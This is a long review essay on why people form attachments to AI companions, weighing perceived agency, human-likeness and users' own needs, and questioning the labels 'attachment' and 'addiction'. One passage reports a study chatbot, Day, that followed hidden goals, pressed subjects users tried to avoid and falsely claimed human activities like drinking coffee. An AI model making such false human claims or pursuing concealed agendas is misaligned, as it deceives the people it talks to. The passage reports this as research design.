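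Perceived agency predicts mutual awareness far better than human-likeness does, but mutual awareness does not seem to explain engagement. In the next regression, the researchers entered the four relationship scores together to predict engagement. Parasocial interaction was a strong predictor (0.65) and connection a weaker one (0.22), while the coefficient for mutual awareness was only 0.04 and not significant. If people bond with a companion as a separate party, we would expect the feeling that the AI knows one is there to matter. Yet this feeling did not help to explain who engaged with a companion once liking and ease were taken into account.

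We can also apply the joint regression to the imagined woman with the companion named Theo, who sees him as having a lot of agency but not as very human-like. Compared with the average user, her high ratings for agency and personification add 0.34 and 0.18 points to her predicted parasocial interaction. Her low ratings for anthropomorphism and animacy subtract 0.35 and 0.16, which leaves her almost exactly at the average. If we also count her low rating for experience, whose coefficient was not significant, she falls about 0.2 points below average. In this model, agency can offset a lack of human-likeness but doesn't outweigh it.

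### From the relationship to the outcomes

The joint regression that includes agency predicts only parasocial interaction and the other relationship scores. Hwang and colleagues used further regressions to predict parasocial interaction from the other relationship scores, and outcomes from parasocial interaction. They did not report a regression for these users that predicts withdrawal, or any other outcome, from all seven perceptions at once. The claim that agency matters more than human-likeness for signs of addiction is therefore inferred from several separate results.

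In the last regression, engagement was the only kind of interaction that predicted all five outcomes with the other kinds held constant. Its coefficients were 0.69 for relationship intensity, 0.58 for salience, 0.53 for withdrawal and 0.49 for tolerance, but only 0.21 for attachment. Deliberate disclosure was a much better predictor of attachment, at 0.47. This is not very surprising, because the two scales have similar items. One disclosure item is about sharing to feel emotionally supported, and one attachment item is about turning to the companion for comfort and assurance.

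The intimacy of users' disclosures predicted withdrawal about as well as engagement did (0.51). Users who had told a companion their most private thoughts expected to miss it more than other equally engaged users did. Honesty, however, had coefficients of about -0.35 for salience, tolerance and withdrawal. Perhaps some of the most absorbed users were playing a character, which is common on Character.ai, but the survey didn't ask about this.

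Multiplying the coefficients of the three joint regressions gives a rough estimate of how much agency contributes by itself. For the chain to salience, this gives 0.27 × 0.65 × 0.58, or about 0.10 points for each point of agency. A user one standard deviation higher in agency would score about 0.13 points higher on salience, compared with half a point in the simple chain. The same calculation for anthropomorphism gives about 0.09 points. If we add the routes through mutual awareness, connection and coordination, the estimates rise to about 0.24 points for agency and 0.10 for anthropomorphism.

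This calculation is crude because the regressions were not designed for it and it ignores any influence that does not pass through engagement. But it suggests that agency still matters more than human-likeness, though it accounts for much less than the simple chains imply. Most users would not notice a quarter-point difference in how preoccupied they are.

### What the agency scale measures

Hwang and colleagues interpret their results as showing that a companion's responsiveness and technical capability matter. They describe agency as the capacity to respond, and suggest that designers might make companions less responsive to protect users from dependence. But none of the seven capacities on the agency scale is about responding. A slow, terse companion could score high on memory, planning and most of the others.

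Other scales in the same survey come closer to what the researchers have in mind. The animacy scale includes the pair apathetic/responsive. The personification scale includes a choice between "not autonomous" and "autonomous", and another between a mere program and something with its own will. These items would have been a reasonable starting point for testing whether people bond with something that seems autonomous. Personification had about half the coefficient of agency for parasocial interaction, but its scale also includes items about emotion and a consistent personality, so it is not a clean measure of autonomy either.

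The boundary between agency and human-likeness is also partly a matter of definition. The paper defines anthropomorphism in the usual broad sense, which would include most of the agency scale. Its anthropomorphism scale is much narrower, using only four of the Godspeed word pairs because the researchers left out the one about elegant movement. The regression therefore compares the perception of certain mental abilities with a general impression of being humanlike. Someone who believes that people bond with AI because it seems human could accept all the results in the table and still argue that thinking, remembering and understanding feelings are what make it seem human.

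Overlap between the scales probably explains part of why agency had larger coefficients than anthropomorphism. A user who agrees that the companion can think and remember has almost agreed that it "was aware of me", which is one of the items for mutual awareness. The coefficient of 0.68 may therefore mainly reflect people answering similar questions in similar ways. Agency overlaps less with parasocial interaction. One parasocial interaction item, about the companion understanding what the user wants to know, resembles agency, but another, about seeing it as "a natural, down-to-earth person", resembles anthropomorphism. Agency still had the larger coefficient for parasocial interaction, though not by a clear margin.

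The order of events is also uncertain, particularly for agency. People who talk to a companion every night give it more to remember and more chances to bring up something from last week. If the product stores any of this, the companion will show more memory to its heaviest users. They would then rate its agency higher because they use it so much, even if their first impression was no different from anyone else's. A four-week follow-up by the same researchers with a generic chatbot found the same associations but did not vary agency experimentally.

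### How a chatbot comes to seem to have an agenda

Interviews can show what gives users the impression of agency. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat with a companion called Day for an average of 26 days and then interviewed them. Participants averaged nine sessions and about three and a half hours of conversation. Most were students or young professionals, and their average age was 24.

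Day did have an agenda. Before each session, one language model read all the earlier conversations and wrote a profile of the participant, a list of memories and a set of goals, such as exploring where someone's feelings of guilt came from. A second model used these notes to hold the conversation. The researchers also gave Day one of two strategies. With the "vertical" strategy, it pursued a subject in depth even when the participant tried to avoid it, and with the "horizontal" strategy, it acted "bored" and changed the subject. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 participants encountered both. None of the participants knew about the strategies until the interview.

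Half the participants said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because it asked so many questions. It also gave this impression when it refused to go along with them. One woman said that when she was upset, ChatGPT simply agreed with her, which made her spiral further, whereas Day told her it was more curious about something else. She described this as Day having a mind of its own. Another participant was startled when he tried to drop a subject and Day protested that it was now invested.

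Yun and colleagues conclude that memory was the strongest cue for agency. Their counts don't clearly support this, since only six participants described Day's memory as a form of agency, while 16 noticed Day adjusting to their feedback. But memory may matter more for the relationship than for the impression that Day has an agenda. Thirteen participants became more confident and forthcoming when Day remembered details about them, which resembles Hwang and colleagues' proposal that perceived agency leads to disclosure.

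Participants' reactions to Day's claims to be human are the most useful finding for comparing agency with human-likeness. The researchers had instructed Day to present itself as a human, although participants knew from the consent form that they would be talking to an AI. Five participants objected when Day said it had just made coffee or eaten lunch. One said that this should have made her feel more immersed but had the opposite effect. For these people, Day's memory and initiative could make it more convincing, but false human details made it less convincing.

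Human-like style may also have mattered. Day wrote like a friend, and 15 participants appreciated how it matched their tone. The study had no version of Day with a memory but a machine-like style, or with a human-like style but no memory, so the effects of memory and style cannot be separated.

Persistence also lost its effect once it became predictable. When Day kept returning to the same subjects, eight participants felt that it was "fake" and began to see a script instead of a partner with intentions. A chatbot seems to need some variety to give a lasting impression of agency, and asking more questions alone won't create that impression.

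At the end of the interview, the researchers showed participants the profiles, goals and strategies that had guided Day. All reinterpreted their conversations to some extent, and three laughed at themselves for changing their behaviour in the hope of influencing Day. Yet many still said that Day "wanted depth" or had "decided" to move on, and 16 still considered it responsive to them. One possibility is that people keep the impression of agency even after learning how the system works. Another is that such language is just convenient, as when a driver says a car doesn't want to start. The interviews don't show which is right, although 13 of the 22 participants consistently called Day "it".

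The study also didn't measure attachment, and few participants seem to have formed a close bond with Day. People who have formed close bonds with AI companions describe some of the same cues. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 people whose companions were based on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, a survey of 43 people, and about 42,000 Reddit posts and comments. The interviewees' relationships had lasted almost ten months on average. None had intended to start a romance with an AI, and several had begun by asking for help with job applications or creative writing.

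Users' companions came to seem like distinct individuals because of what they did. Some chose their own names, and one suddenly addressed its user as "wife". Others disagreed with the user, and a few people described being "called out" by their companion as a milestone in the relationship. Survey respondents reported that improvements to the platform, such as a larger memory, had deepened the relationship and made the companion seem more autonomous. These reports fit the view that people bond with something that acts independently of them. A companion that only flattered and obeyed probably wouldn't have the same effect.

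But these actions are also very human. A companion that picks a name, gets angry or confesses its feelings shows agency and human-likeness at once. The survey can't separate the two, because Lee and colleagues had to remove the questions on anthropomorphism from the versions they shared in two of the communities, where people worried that the questions implied AI consciousness. Some of the apparent initiative may also have come from the users. Several had written instructions for their companion's personality, and one thought her companion's flirtatious manner mirrored her own.

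The interview studies also define agency differently from the survey. Lee and colleagues define it as a perceived capacity to act intentionally, and Yun and colleagues focus on who steers the conversation. Hwang and colleagues' scale includes planning but mostly covers other abilities, such as memory, thought and self-control. A user may think a companion has all of these abilities and still find that it never takes the initiative. The interviews therefore make the broader idea more plausible but do not show that the survey measured agency in the same sense.

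They also suggest that agency can drive people away. One participant felt "pushed" by Day's questions and wanted time to catch her breath, and another ended sessions early out of annoyance. The survey of current Replika and Character.ai users would have missed people who gave up a companion for such reasons, so it may make agency look more reliably attractive than it is.

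## The view that the user's own needs come first

Some users of the chatbot Day opened up once it remembered details about them, while one found it so annoying that they ended sessions early. They were all using much the same chatbot, so the difference probably lies partly in the users. On this view, people see a person in the machine because they wanted one before they started using it.

Suppose two flatmates install the same companion app, which gives both the same human cues and shows both the same abilities. One has friends round most evenings and finds the companion's sympathy glib. The other is looking for company after a break-up and misses having someone to tell about her day. She takes the same sentences as kindness, begins to think of the companion as someone who cares, and comes to rely on it.

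If this view is right, what people want before they first talk to a companion should predict who will see it as humanlike and who will become attached to it.

### The three-factor theory

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out the theory behind this view in *On seeing human* (2007). Their theory proposes three factors to explain why people attribute human qualities to some things and not others, and why some people do so more readily.

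One factor is knowledge of humans, or "elicited agent knowledge". People know much more about being human than about being anything else, so they apply that knowledge whenever something seems to fit it. According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, features such as eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger it.

Another need is to understand and predict, which is called "effectance motivation" in the theory. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a chapter by Waytz, traces the term to the psychologist Robert White, who used it in 1959 for the desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings. A man whose laptop always seems to crash before a deadline may decide that it has a grudge against him, because a motive makes the crashes feel less random. A user might likewise attribute motives to a companion that is affectionate one day and distant the next.

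The last factor, and the one that matters most to this view, is "sociality motivation", the desire for contact with others. The theory predicts that people who don't feel connected to other people will be more likely to see human qualities in nonhuman things.

Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci tested this view in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016). Among 178 participants, lonelier people were more likely to attribute human traits to nonhuman things, as earlier research had found with objects such as an alarm clock that moves away from the sleeper. Reminding people of a close, supportive relationship reduced this tendency. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed how connected people felt while the objects stayed the same.

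Other research points the opposite way. PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (2023) describes three studies in which people who felt more connected to others were more interested in robots, and this interest made them more inclined to see robots as human. None of the participants interacted with a robot, but the studies suggest that people can want to meet a new kind of social partner even when they don't lack human connection.

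### Three weeks with Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested the view with an actual companion chatbot. They recruited 183 adults, aged 18 to 72, and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof. Of these adults, 155 completed the study, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

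On the first day, before participants knew which task they would get, they rated how much they wanted support, company and someone to talk to "right now". They also completed a 20-item loneliness scale. On days 7, 14 and 21, they rated how human Replika or the word games seemed, and how harmful or helpful the activity had been for their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. The researchers first looked at the size of these reported effects, whether good or bad.

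The table shows the main rank correlations (Spearman's rho), which measure how closely people's order on one score matches their order on another. The later ratings are averaged over the three surveys.

| Association | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to connect on day 1 and later anthropomorphism | 0.40 | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Loneliness on day 1 and later anthropomorphism | 0.03 (n.s.) | -0.04 (n.s.) |
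| Anthropomorphism and size of reported social effects | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The first row is good evidence for the view. Participants stated their wish for company before they had used Replika for the study, so it can't have resulted from growing fond of it over the three weeks. The sample was small, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.6. Even so, by a rough calculation, a gap as large as the one between Replika and the word games would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

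The second row is more surprising. Guingrich and Graziano cite an earlier experiment in which people who were told they were likely to end up alone then saw more mind in artificial agents. The difference may be that such experiments create a sudden wish for company, whereas people who have been lonely for years may have come to distrust others and stopped looking for it. If so, the need that matters is the wish for company, which people who lack company don't always have.

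The anthropomorphism score averages four scales, for experience, consciousness, agency and human-likeness. The trial therefore can't show whether people who want company see more feeling in a companion, more agency or both. Nor does it help decide between the two views that start from the companion.

Guingrich and Graziano also tested a path from wanting to connect, through anthropomorphism, to the size of the reported social effects. The first link had a coefficient of 0.54 and the second 0.30, which gives 0.16 for the whole path, a little over half of the total association between wanting to connect and the reported effects. The 95% confidence interval for the whole path, 0.03 to 0.33, only just excludes zero.

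The second link is also hard to interpret, because it was equally strong (0.31) among people who played word games such as Wordle, few of whom can have formed a relationship with the game. The link may arise because some people give more extreme answers than others, whatever the question.

Most people who saw Replika as human said the effects were good. By day 21, the correlation between anthropomorphism and how helpful users found Replika for their relationships was 0.71. But anthropomorphism had no significant association with scores on a separate 18-item scale of social health, which asks about things like satisfaction with friendships, so those scores don't confirm the benefit that users reported.

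The researchers randomised who used Replika but not who saw it as human, and the people who saw it that way may have differed from the rest in many other ways. One difference was their attitude to AI. The researchers used a statistical method to select the most useful of 29 first-day characteristics. The desire to connect was selected, but its coefficient was only 0.03, compared with 0.25 for a positive personal attitude to AI. The scales are not identical, but what people already thought of AI may well have mattered more than how much they wanted to connect.

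In the randomised comparison, Replika users and word-game players did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported social effects. But on day 7, the Replika users had a stronger desire to connect than the players, averaging 1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale. The gap was similar on day 14 and had disappeared by day 21. So talking to an AI companion may temporarily increase the desire for company, which complicates the idea that the need comes first.

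Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Fourteen of the Replika users had kept using it after the study ended, and six were still using it at the time of the survey. Among the word-game players, 40 had kept playing after the study ended. Guingrich and Graziano report that they found no evidence that companion chatbots are more addictive than word games.

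This is evidence against the idea that anyone who tries a companion will get hooked. But regular use alone does not show addiction, since someone can play Wordle every morning without being addicted, and the follow-up did not measure salience, tolerance or withdrawal. It also compared whole groups, while the view predicts that the few people who stayed with Replika would be those who had most wanted company at the start.

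### Anxious and avoidant users

A wish for reassurance can be momentary, but some people want reassurance in almost all their relationships. Psychologists describe such lasting differences between people with two dimensions, attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance. People high in attachment anxiety worry that others will leave them and seek a great deal of closeness, while people high in attachment avoidance keep others at a distance. People low in both are called secure.

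An anxious person might find an AI companion especially attractive because it always answers and never leaves. In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Heng and Zhang (2025) surveyed Chinese adults in the spring of 2024 and analysed 504 responses (average age 22.5). They measured attachment anxiety, emotional attachment to the AI, the tendency to anthropomorphise, and problematic use. One item for problematic use is "I tried to reduce my use of CAI [conversational AI] but was unsuccessful". Scales based on Griffiths's components usually count such failed attempts as relapse, which Hwang and colleagues did not measure.

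Attachment anxiety correlated at 0.50 with emotional attachment to the AI and at 0.48 with problematic use. Both associations were stronger among people who tended to see AI as human. The table, calculated from the paper's regressions, shows how much higher people scored for each additional point of attachment anxiety. "Weak" and "strong" mean one standard deviation below and above the average tendency to anthropomorphise.

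| Outcome | Weak tendency | Strong tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment (1 to 7) | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Problematic use, with emotional attachment held constant | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The claim that anxiety predicts problematic use only in people who see AI as human-like comes from the last row. It holds when comparing people who are equally attached to their AI. Without that restriction, anxious people who don't see AI as human-like also report slightly more problematic use, because they tend to be somewhat more attached.

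These results fit the view, but other explanations are possible. The scale for the tendency to anthropomorphise includes the item "I think AI is alive", which is an opinion about AI rather than a general habit of seeing human traits in nonhuman things. People might have formed that opinion because they were already attached. Emotional attachment and problematic use also correlated at 0.80, so the survey hardly distinguishes a strong bond from a harmful one. Heng and Zhang suggest that future research could treat anthropomorphism as a step between anxiety and problematic use, which is closer to what the three-factor theory implies.

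If people brought their usual insecurities to AI, those who worry about their partners should also worry about their chatbots. Yang and Oshio (2025), in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, developed a seven-item scale to measure insecurity towards AI. Four items cover anxiety, such as "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection", and three cover avoidance, such as "I prefer not to be too close to AI". Yang and Oshio gave the scale to 242 Chinese adults with an average age of 24.

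Anxiety towards AI correlated only weakly with anxiety towards people (0.17), and avoidance of AI did not correlate with avoidance of people (0.00). The scale may partly explain this, because average anxiety towards AI was only 2.3 out of 7. Most participants wanted very little affection from AI, so their scores varied little. The low scores may also reflect the sample, which consisted of users of AI in general rather than users of companions. Still, the results suggest that a person's style in human relationships is a poor predictor of how they will relate to a chatbot. People with more anxiety towards AI also did not use it more often.

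The pattern was different again among people who had chosen a companion. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 active users, most of them recruited from Replika communities. They measured how intimate users felt with their companion, using statements such as "My AI companion cares deeply for me". Lonelier users felt only slightly more intimate overall (standardised coefficient 0.13).

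The association was weak on average, but it differed between insecure and secure users. Among insecure users, who were high in anxiety, avoidance or both, loneliness went with more intimacy (0.25). Among secure users, it went with somewhat less (-0.17), though this could be due to chance. Within the insecure group, the association was clear in avoidant users, whether or not they were also anxious, but not in those who were only anxious.

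Avoidant people usually keep their distance from others, but Ciriello and colleagues suggest that a companion feels safer to them because they can control it and it won't reject them. In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026), one student similarly described ChatGPT as a possible "crutch" that would spare them from being vulnerable with another person. Securely attached students in the same study treated it as a supplement to the people they already relied on. But Lin and Hou interviewed only seven students, and only about 28 of the 277 companion users were purely avoidant, so the finding needs to be repeated with larger groups.

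These users may want closeness without the risks of another person, and some may prefer an AI companion precisely because it isn't a person. That would fit poorly with the simplest version of the view, in which people see a person in the machine because they want one.

### Does loneliness come before chatbot use?

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed adults for a year to find out whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the other way round. According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), the 2,149 participants came from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, and answered up to four surveys, four months apart. Only 979 completed all four. At any one time, between 26% and 30% used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice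 on life decisions as well as seeking company.

People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes in the next, as this view predicts. The same was true of people who felt less socially connected on a broader measure.

In the reverse direction, increased chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation four months later, but not a significant fall in social connection. Emotional isolation was measured with a single question, which makes the measure less stable. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The study was also observational, so something else in people's lives could have caused both changes. The researchers did ask about events such as moving house or a break-up, and these were not followed by more chatbot use.

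The study supports the first step of the view, that users' needs lead them to use chatbots. It isn't evidence for the later steps, since lonely people might turn to a chatbot without seeing it as a person.

Experiments that assign people to use a chatbot provide better evidence on whether chatbot use makes people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier and less satisfied with life. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to AI also ate more meals alone and saw less of friends and family, even though they enjoyed the conversations.

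A smaller trial found a slight improvement instead. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that two weeks of daily messages to a chatbot reduced first-semester students' loneliness by about 2%, the same as writing one sentence a day in a journal. Texting a randomly chosen fellow student reduced it by about 9%. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks the chatbot helped less because students had no chance to give anything back.

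Epley, one of the psychologists behind the three-factor theory, told Osmonbekov when discussing the French results that a conversation with a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. If he is right, the need that draws people to a companion may remain after they have talked to it, and they may return to it. This is one way a need could turn into steadily increasing use, but neither experiment measured tolerance or attachment.

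### Why one companion and not another?

The view doesn't easily explain why the same person bonds with one system and not another. A widower who tries three apps in a week may delete two and grow fond of the third. He is just as lonely with each of them, so his need can't be the reason for the difference.

Experiments that vary the chatbot support this objection. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend* describes one in which a deliberately useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness, and a helpful but unemotional one reduced it a little. A friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced it about as much as talking to a human did. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes research in which warm replies mattered more for closeness than the depth of the chatbot's questions.

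Supporters can reply that the three-factor theory never relied on need alone. The widower wants company, but an app still has to offer something he recognizes from his knowledge of people, such as a warm voice or a well-timed joke. The trial with Replika supports this reply. Wanting to connect predicted how human Replika seemed to people but not how human the word games seemed, so the wish for company doesn't make people see a person in just anything.

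The reply works, but it makes the view less distinctive. If a bond requires both the need and the cues, then need explains who forms one, and the companion's human-likeness or agency may still explain why they bond with that companion rather than another.

None of the people whom Lee and colleagues interviewed about their AI partners had set out to find one. A supporter of this view could say that they wanted company without realising it, but if researchers infer the need from the attachment, no finding could disprove the view. They have to measure the need beforehand, as Guingrich and Graziano did, or change it deliberately, for example with Bartz and colleagues' reminder of a close relationship. If need drives attachment, people who have just thought about a good friend should see the same companion as less like a person and bond with it more slowly.

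## The view that attachment and addiction are the wrong names

Human-likeness, perceived agency and the user's own needs are rival explanations for attachment to AI companions and signs of addiction to them. Some researchers argue that both outcomes are misnamed. They accept that people enjoy talking to AI companions, confide in them and miss them, but doubt that this amounts to an attachment bond or an addiction. If the surveys have mostly measured fondness and frequent use, a link between perceived agency and "withdrawal" may mainly reflect how much people like their companions, and be weak evidence that their use is a problem.

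### Do the bonds qualify as attachment?

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues made this objection in a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, before accepting words like "attachment" and "addiction", the team wanted to find out what researchers had measured. They examined 12 original studies from 2010 to 2025, ten of them peer-reviewed and two preprints.

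The reviewers looked for Bowlby's four features of attachment: seeking closeness, a safe haven, a secure base and distress at separation. They also looked for signs of problematic use, namely loss of control over the habit, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite conflict and harm. The 12 studies did not establish a true attachment bond or a distinct addiction. The reviewers concluded that involvement with AI varies widely and does not follow a single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

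One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika. About 90% of them reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These results don't establish attachment, because they don't show whether the students turned to Replika first when something went wrong, whether it made them bolder in the rest of their lives, or whether they would have suffered without it.

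The reviewers also treated robots, scripted chatbots and generative systems separately, because physical presence and flexible conversation create different conditions for a bond. By this reasoning, nursing-home residents' fondness for the robot dog Aibo is weak evidence about people who text with Replika.

A serious weakness of the review is that the logs of the original database search did not survive, so other researchers cannot repeat the search or find out which studies the team excluded. Without the logs, the team had to check every source against published records. It dropped a doctoral dissertation and a healthcare survey and added a study it had overlooked, and it may have missed others. The conclusion is therefore safer as a judgment on these 12 studies than on the whole field. Researchers who never asked about a secure base also can't show that users lacked one, so the review shows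 that attachment is unproven but does not rule it out.

Others share the reviewers' doubts. In *Exploring Emotional Connections*, Mitchell and Jeon reviewed research on attachment to robots and called for a firmer basis in attachment theory. Neuroscience News, reporting on Yang and Oshio's scale for insecurity towards AI, cautions that the findings do not mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a newer 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed and tested on 1,259 people. It covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI, but these three parts do not correspond to Bowlby's four features either.

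### What the dependence scales measure

The problem is at least as bad for addiction. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, searched two large databases in July 2025 and found 37 studies of problematic AI use. More than half sampled college or university students, and almost all relied on surveys. The reviewers sorted the studies into three groups: behavioural addiction or compulsive use, over-reliance on AI for thinking and studying, and emotional dependence.

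The studies defined their terms differently. One from 2025 treats AI dependency as a form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year says dependence rarely becomes as severe as addiction. The reviewers then read the questionnaire items, where they could obtain them, and judged which of the three things each study had actually measured. The table counts the studies by this classification. Two studies appear in two rows because they combined two definitions.

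| What the study set out to examine | Number of studies | Studies whose items matched |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural addiction or compulsive use | 15 | 7 |
| Over-reliance for thinking and studying | 7 | 2 |
| Emotional dependence | 6 | 1 |

Four of the six studies of emotional dependence used measures of behavioural addiction. The reviewers classified the studies by their own judgment, and others might classify a few differently, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

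Some of the scales are odd. One study of how sentient and warm Replika seemed to users took seven of its items from a fast-food addiction scale. Another team's scale of "dependence on AI", which five other studies in the review used, covers the need to keep up one's image and the fear of becoming obsolete. Someone who has these worries but rarely uses a chatbot could get a fairly high score.

A scale from a study of learners is more important for the question of perception. Its items include "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first describes a loss of control, the second a human-like relationship and the third a convenient tool, but all three count towards one score. People who see ChatGPT as human-like tend to agree with the second statement, so they score higher on "dependence" even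 if they can stop whenever they like. Dagnino and colleagues report that anthropomorphism is associated with emotional dependence across the literature, but with scales like this one, part of that association comes from the questionnaire itself.

Diel and colleagues found that some home-made measures of AI dependence ask about strong emotional attachment but include no indicator of dependence.

### Two users with the same score

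The example items Hwang and colleagues give for salience, tolerance and withdrawal don't mention human-likeness, so they don't have that problem. But two very different people could give the same answers to them.

The salience item is about "spending a lot of time thinking about or chatting with" the companion. A retired bus driver, for example, might spend two hours most afternoons writing a detective story with his companion and work out the next chapter while gardening. He doesn't mind skipping the session on Thursdays, when his daughter visits. He could honestly rate himself 6 out of 7 on this item.

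A student also talks to her companion for about two hours a day, but at night, when she meant to be asleep. She has missed two exams, and she has twice deleted the app and reinstalled it by the weekend. During lectures she thinks about what she will tell it later. She also answers 6. The item covers only how much time people spend on their companion and how often they think about it, and both are high for her and the driver. But the driver's Thursdays suggest that the story doesn't dominate his life, so he doesn't show salience in Griffiths's sense.

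The tolerance item is about "feeling an urge to use my AI companion more and more". The driver gives it a 5 because the story is getting good and he would like three hours a day instead of two, though he enjoys two as much as he did in the spring. The student also gives it a 5, but unlike him she is describing tolerance, because half an hour used to calm her down and now two hours barely do.

Researchers could easily tell the two users apart by asking whether each has tried and failed to cut down, as Heng and Zhang asked, whether anything important has suffered, and whether the same amount of conversation still has the same effect. Hwang and colleagues averaged several statements for each score, and the other statements may separate the two users a little better.

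*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* likewise argues that people who spend similar amounts of time with conversational AI can use it for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions. Researchers therefore need to ask what kind of reliance is involved.

The mislabelling view would also explain the puzzling finding, in the survey of Replika and Character.ai users, that perceived agency was about as strongly associated with attachment as with the signs of addiction. We should expect this if all these scores mostly reflect how involved people are with their companion. The scores are not interchangeable, though, since engagement predicted the signs of addiction much better than it predicted attachment. So the survey probably does distinguish between relying on a companion and being absorbed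 in it, but being absorbed in a companion is not the same as being addicted to it.

### Harm and impairment

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object to the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. They counted at least four scales for it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that a behaviour should count as addictive only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and impaired functioning, and that research on ChatGPT and other conversational AI has not produced such evidence.

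They worry partly because new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, especially when people adopt them quickly, and because researchers have labelled everyday habits as disorders before. They fear that these labels could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

*Can ChatGPT be addictive?*, a viewpoint paper, makes the kind of claim this argument opposes. It points to ChatGPT's personalised replies and emotional validation, and compares the resulting behaviour to known features of addiction, such as growing tolerance. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a product's features can't establish that it has harmed its users.

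The requirement that a behavioural addiction cause harm predates ChatGPT. In 2017 Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues proposed in the journal *Addiction* that a behavioural addiction must cause significant harm or distress, impair functioning and persist over time. Dolan explains that such strict criteria are meant to keep scientists from mistaking ordinary habits for disorders. Billieux co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent judgments.

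Under this definition the bus driver is not addicted, however many hours he spends on his story, but the student might be. The 2017 proposal also excludes behaviour that is a way of coping with something else, which is hard to accept for AI companions. The student may well talk to her companion because she is lonely, and many people with a drinking problem also drink to cope. If coping rules out addiction, most troubled users of companions would not count as addicted, even if their use harmed them.

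The official criteria for gaming disorder, summarised in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), are a useful comparison because video games are another technology that most people use without harm. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, defines the disorder by impaired control, giving gaming increasing priority over other activities, and continuing despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months. Of the three addiction scores in the survey by Hwang and colleagues, only salience resembles any of these features. The American manual, DSM-5, includes preoccupation, tolerance and withdrawal in its proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder, but it requires at least five of nine criteria, so high scores on all three would not be enough for a diagnosis.

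*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* suggests more neutral terms. It uses "engagement" as the general term, which includes confiding in an AI and feeling attached to it, and keeps "dependence" for cases with impaired control or functional harm. These terms would suit most of the survey evidence on companions better than "attachment" and "addiction" do.

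The critics give us good reason not to call high scorers addicts, but their argument doesn't settle whether some users really are addicted. Many of the studies they find unconvincing used scales with very few questions about harm, so those studies can't show whether harm is rare or common. To find out whether some users are addicted, we need evidence from people whose lives have suffered.

### De Freitas on the four marks

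Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School defends the term "attachment". In a May 2026 working paper, which the HBS AI Institute summarises in *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, he argues that users of AI companions show all four marks of an attachment relationship. He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, steadily affirm the user and carry little risk of rejection.

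One piece of evidence for attachment comes from a study of 14 Replika users, probably Xie and Pentina's interviews. The users had made the companion part of their routine at lunch or before bed, possibly for hours at a time. De Freitas treats this routine as a way of staying close, but many people read or watch television every night before bed. Seeking out the companion especially when frightened or upset, as Xie and Pentina's interviewees did, would be stronger evidence. But Xie and Pentina were applying attachment theory, so it is not surprising that they found its categories.

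In another study, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any of their human relationships except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant rated theirs as less close than their human relationships. The contrast suggests that something about Replika, or about the people who choose it, is associated with much stronger feelings. But the critics already accept that users feel close to their companions, and a person can feel close to a friend without depending on that friend as a secure base.

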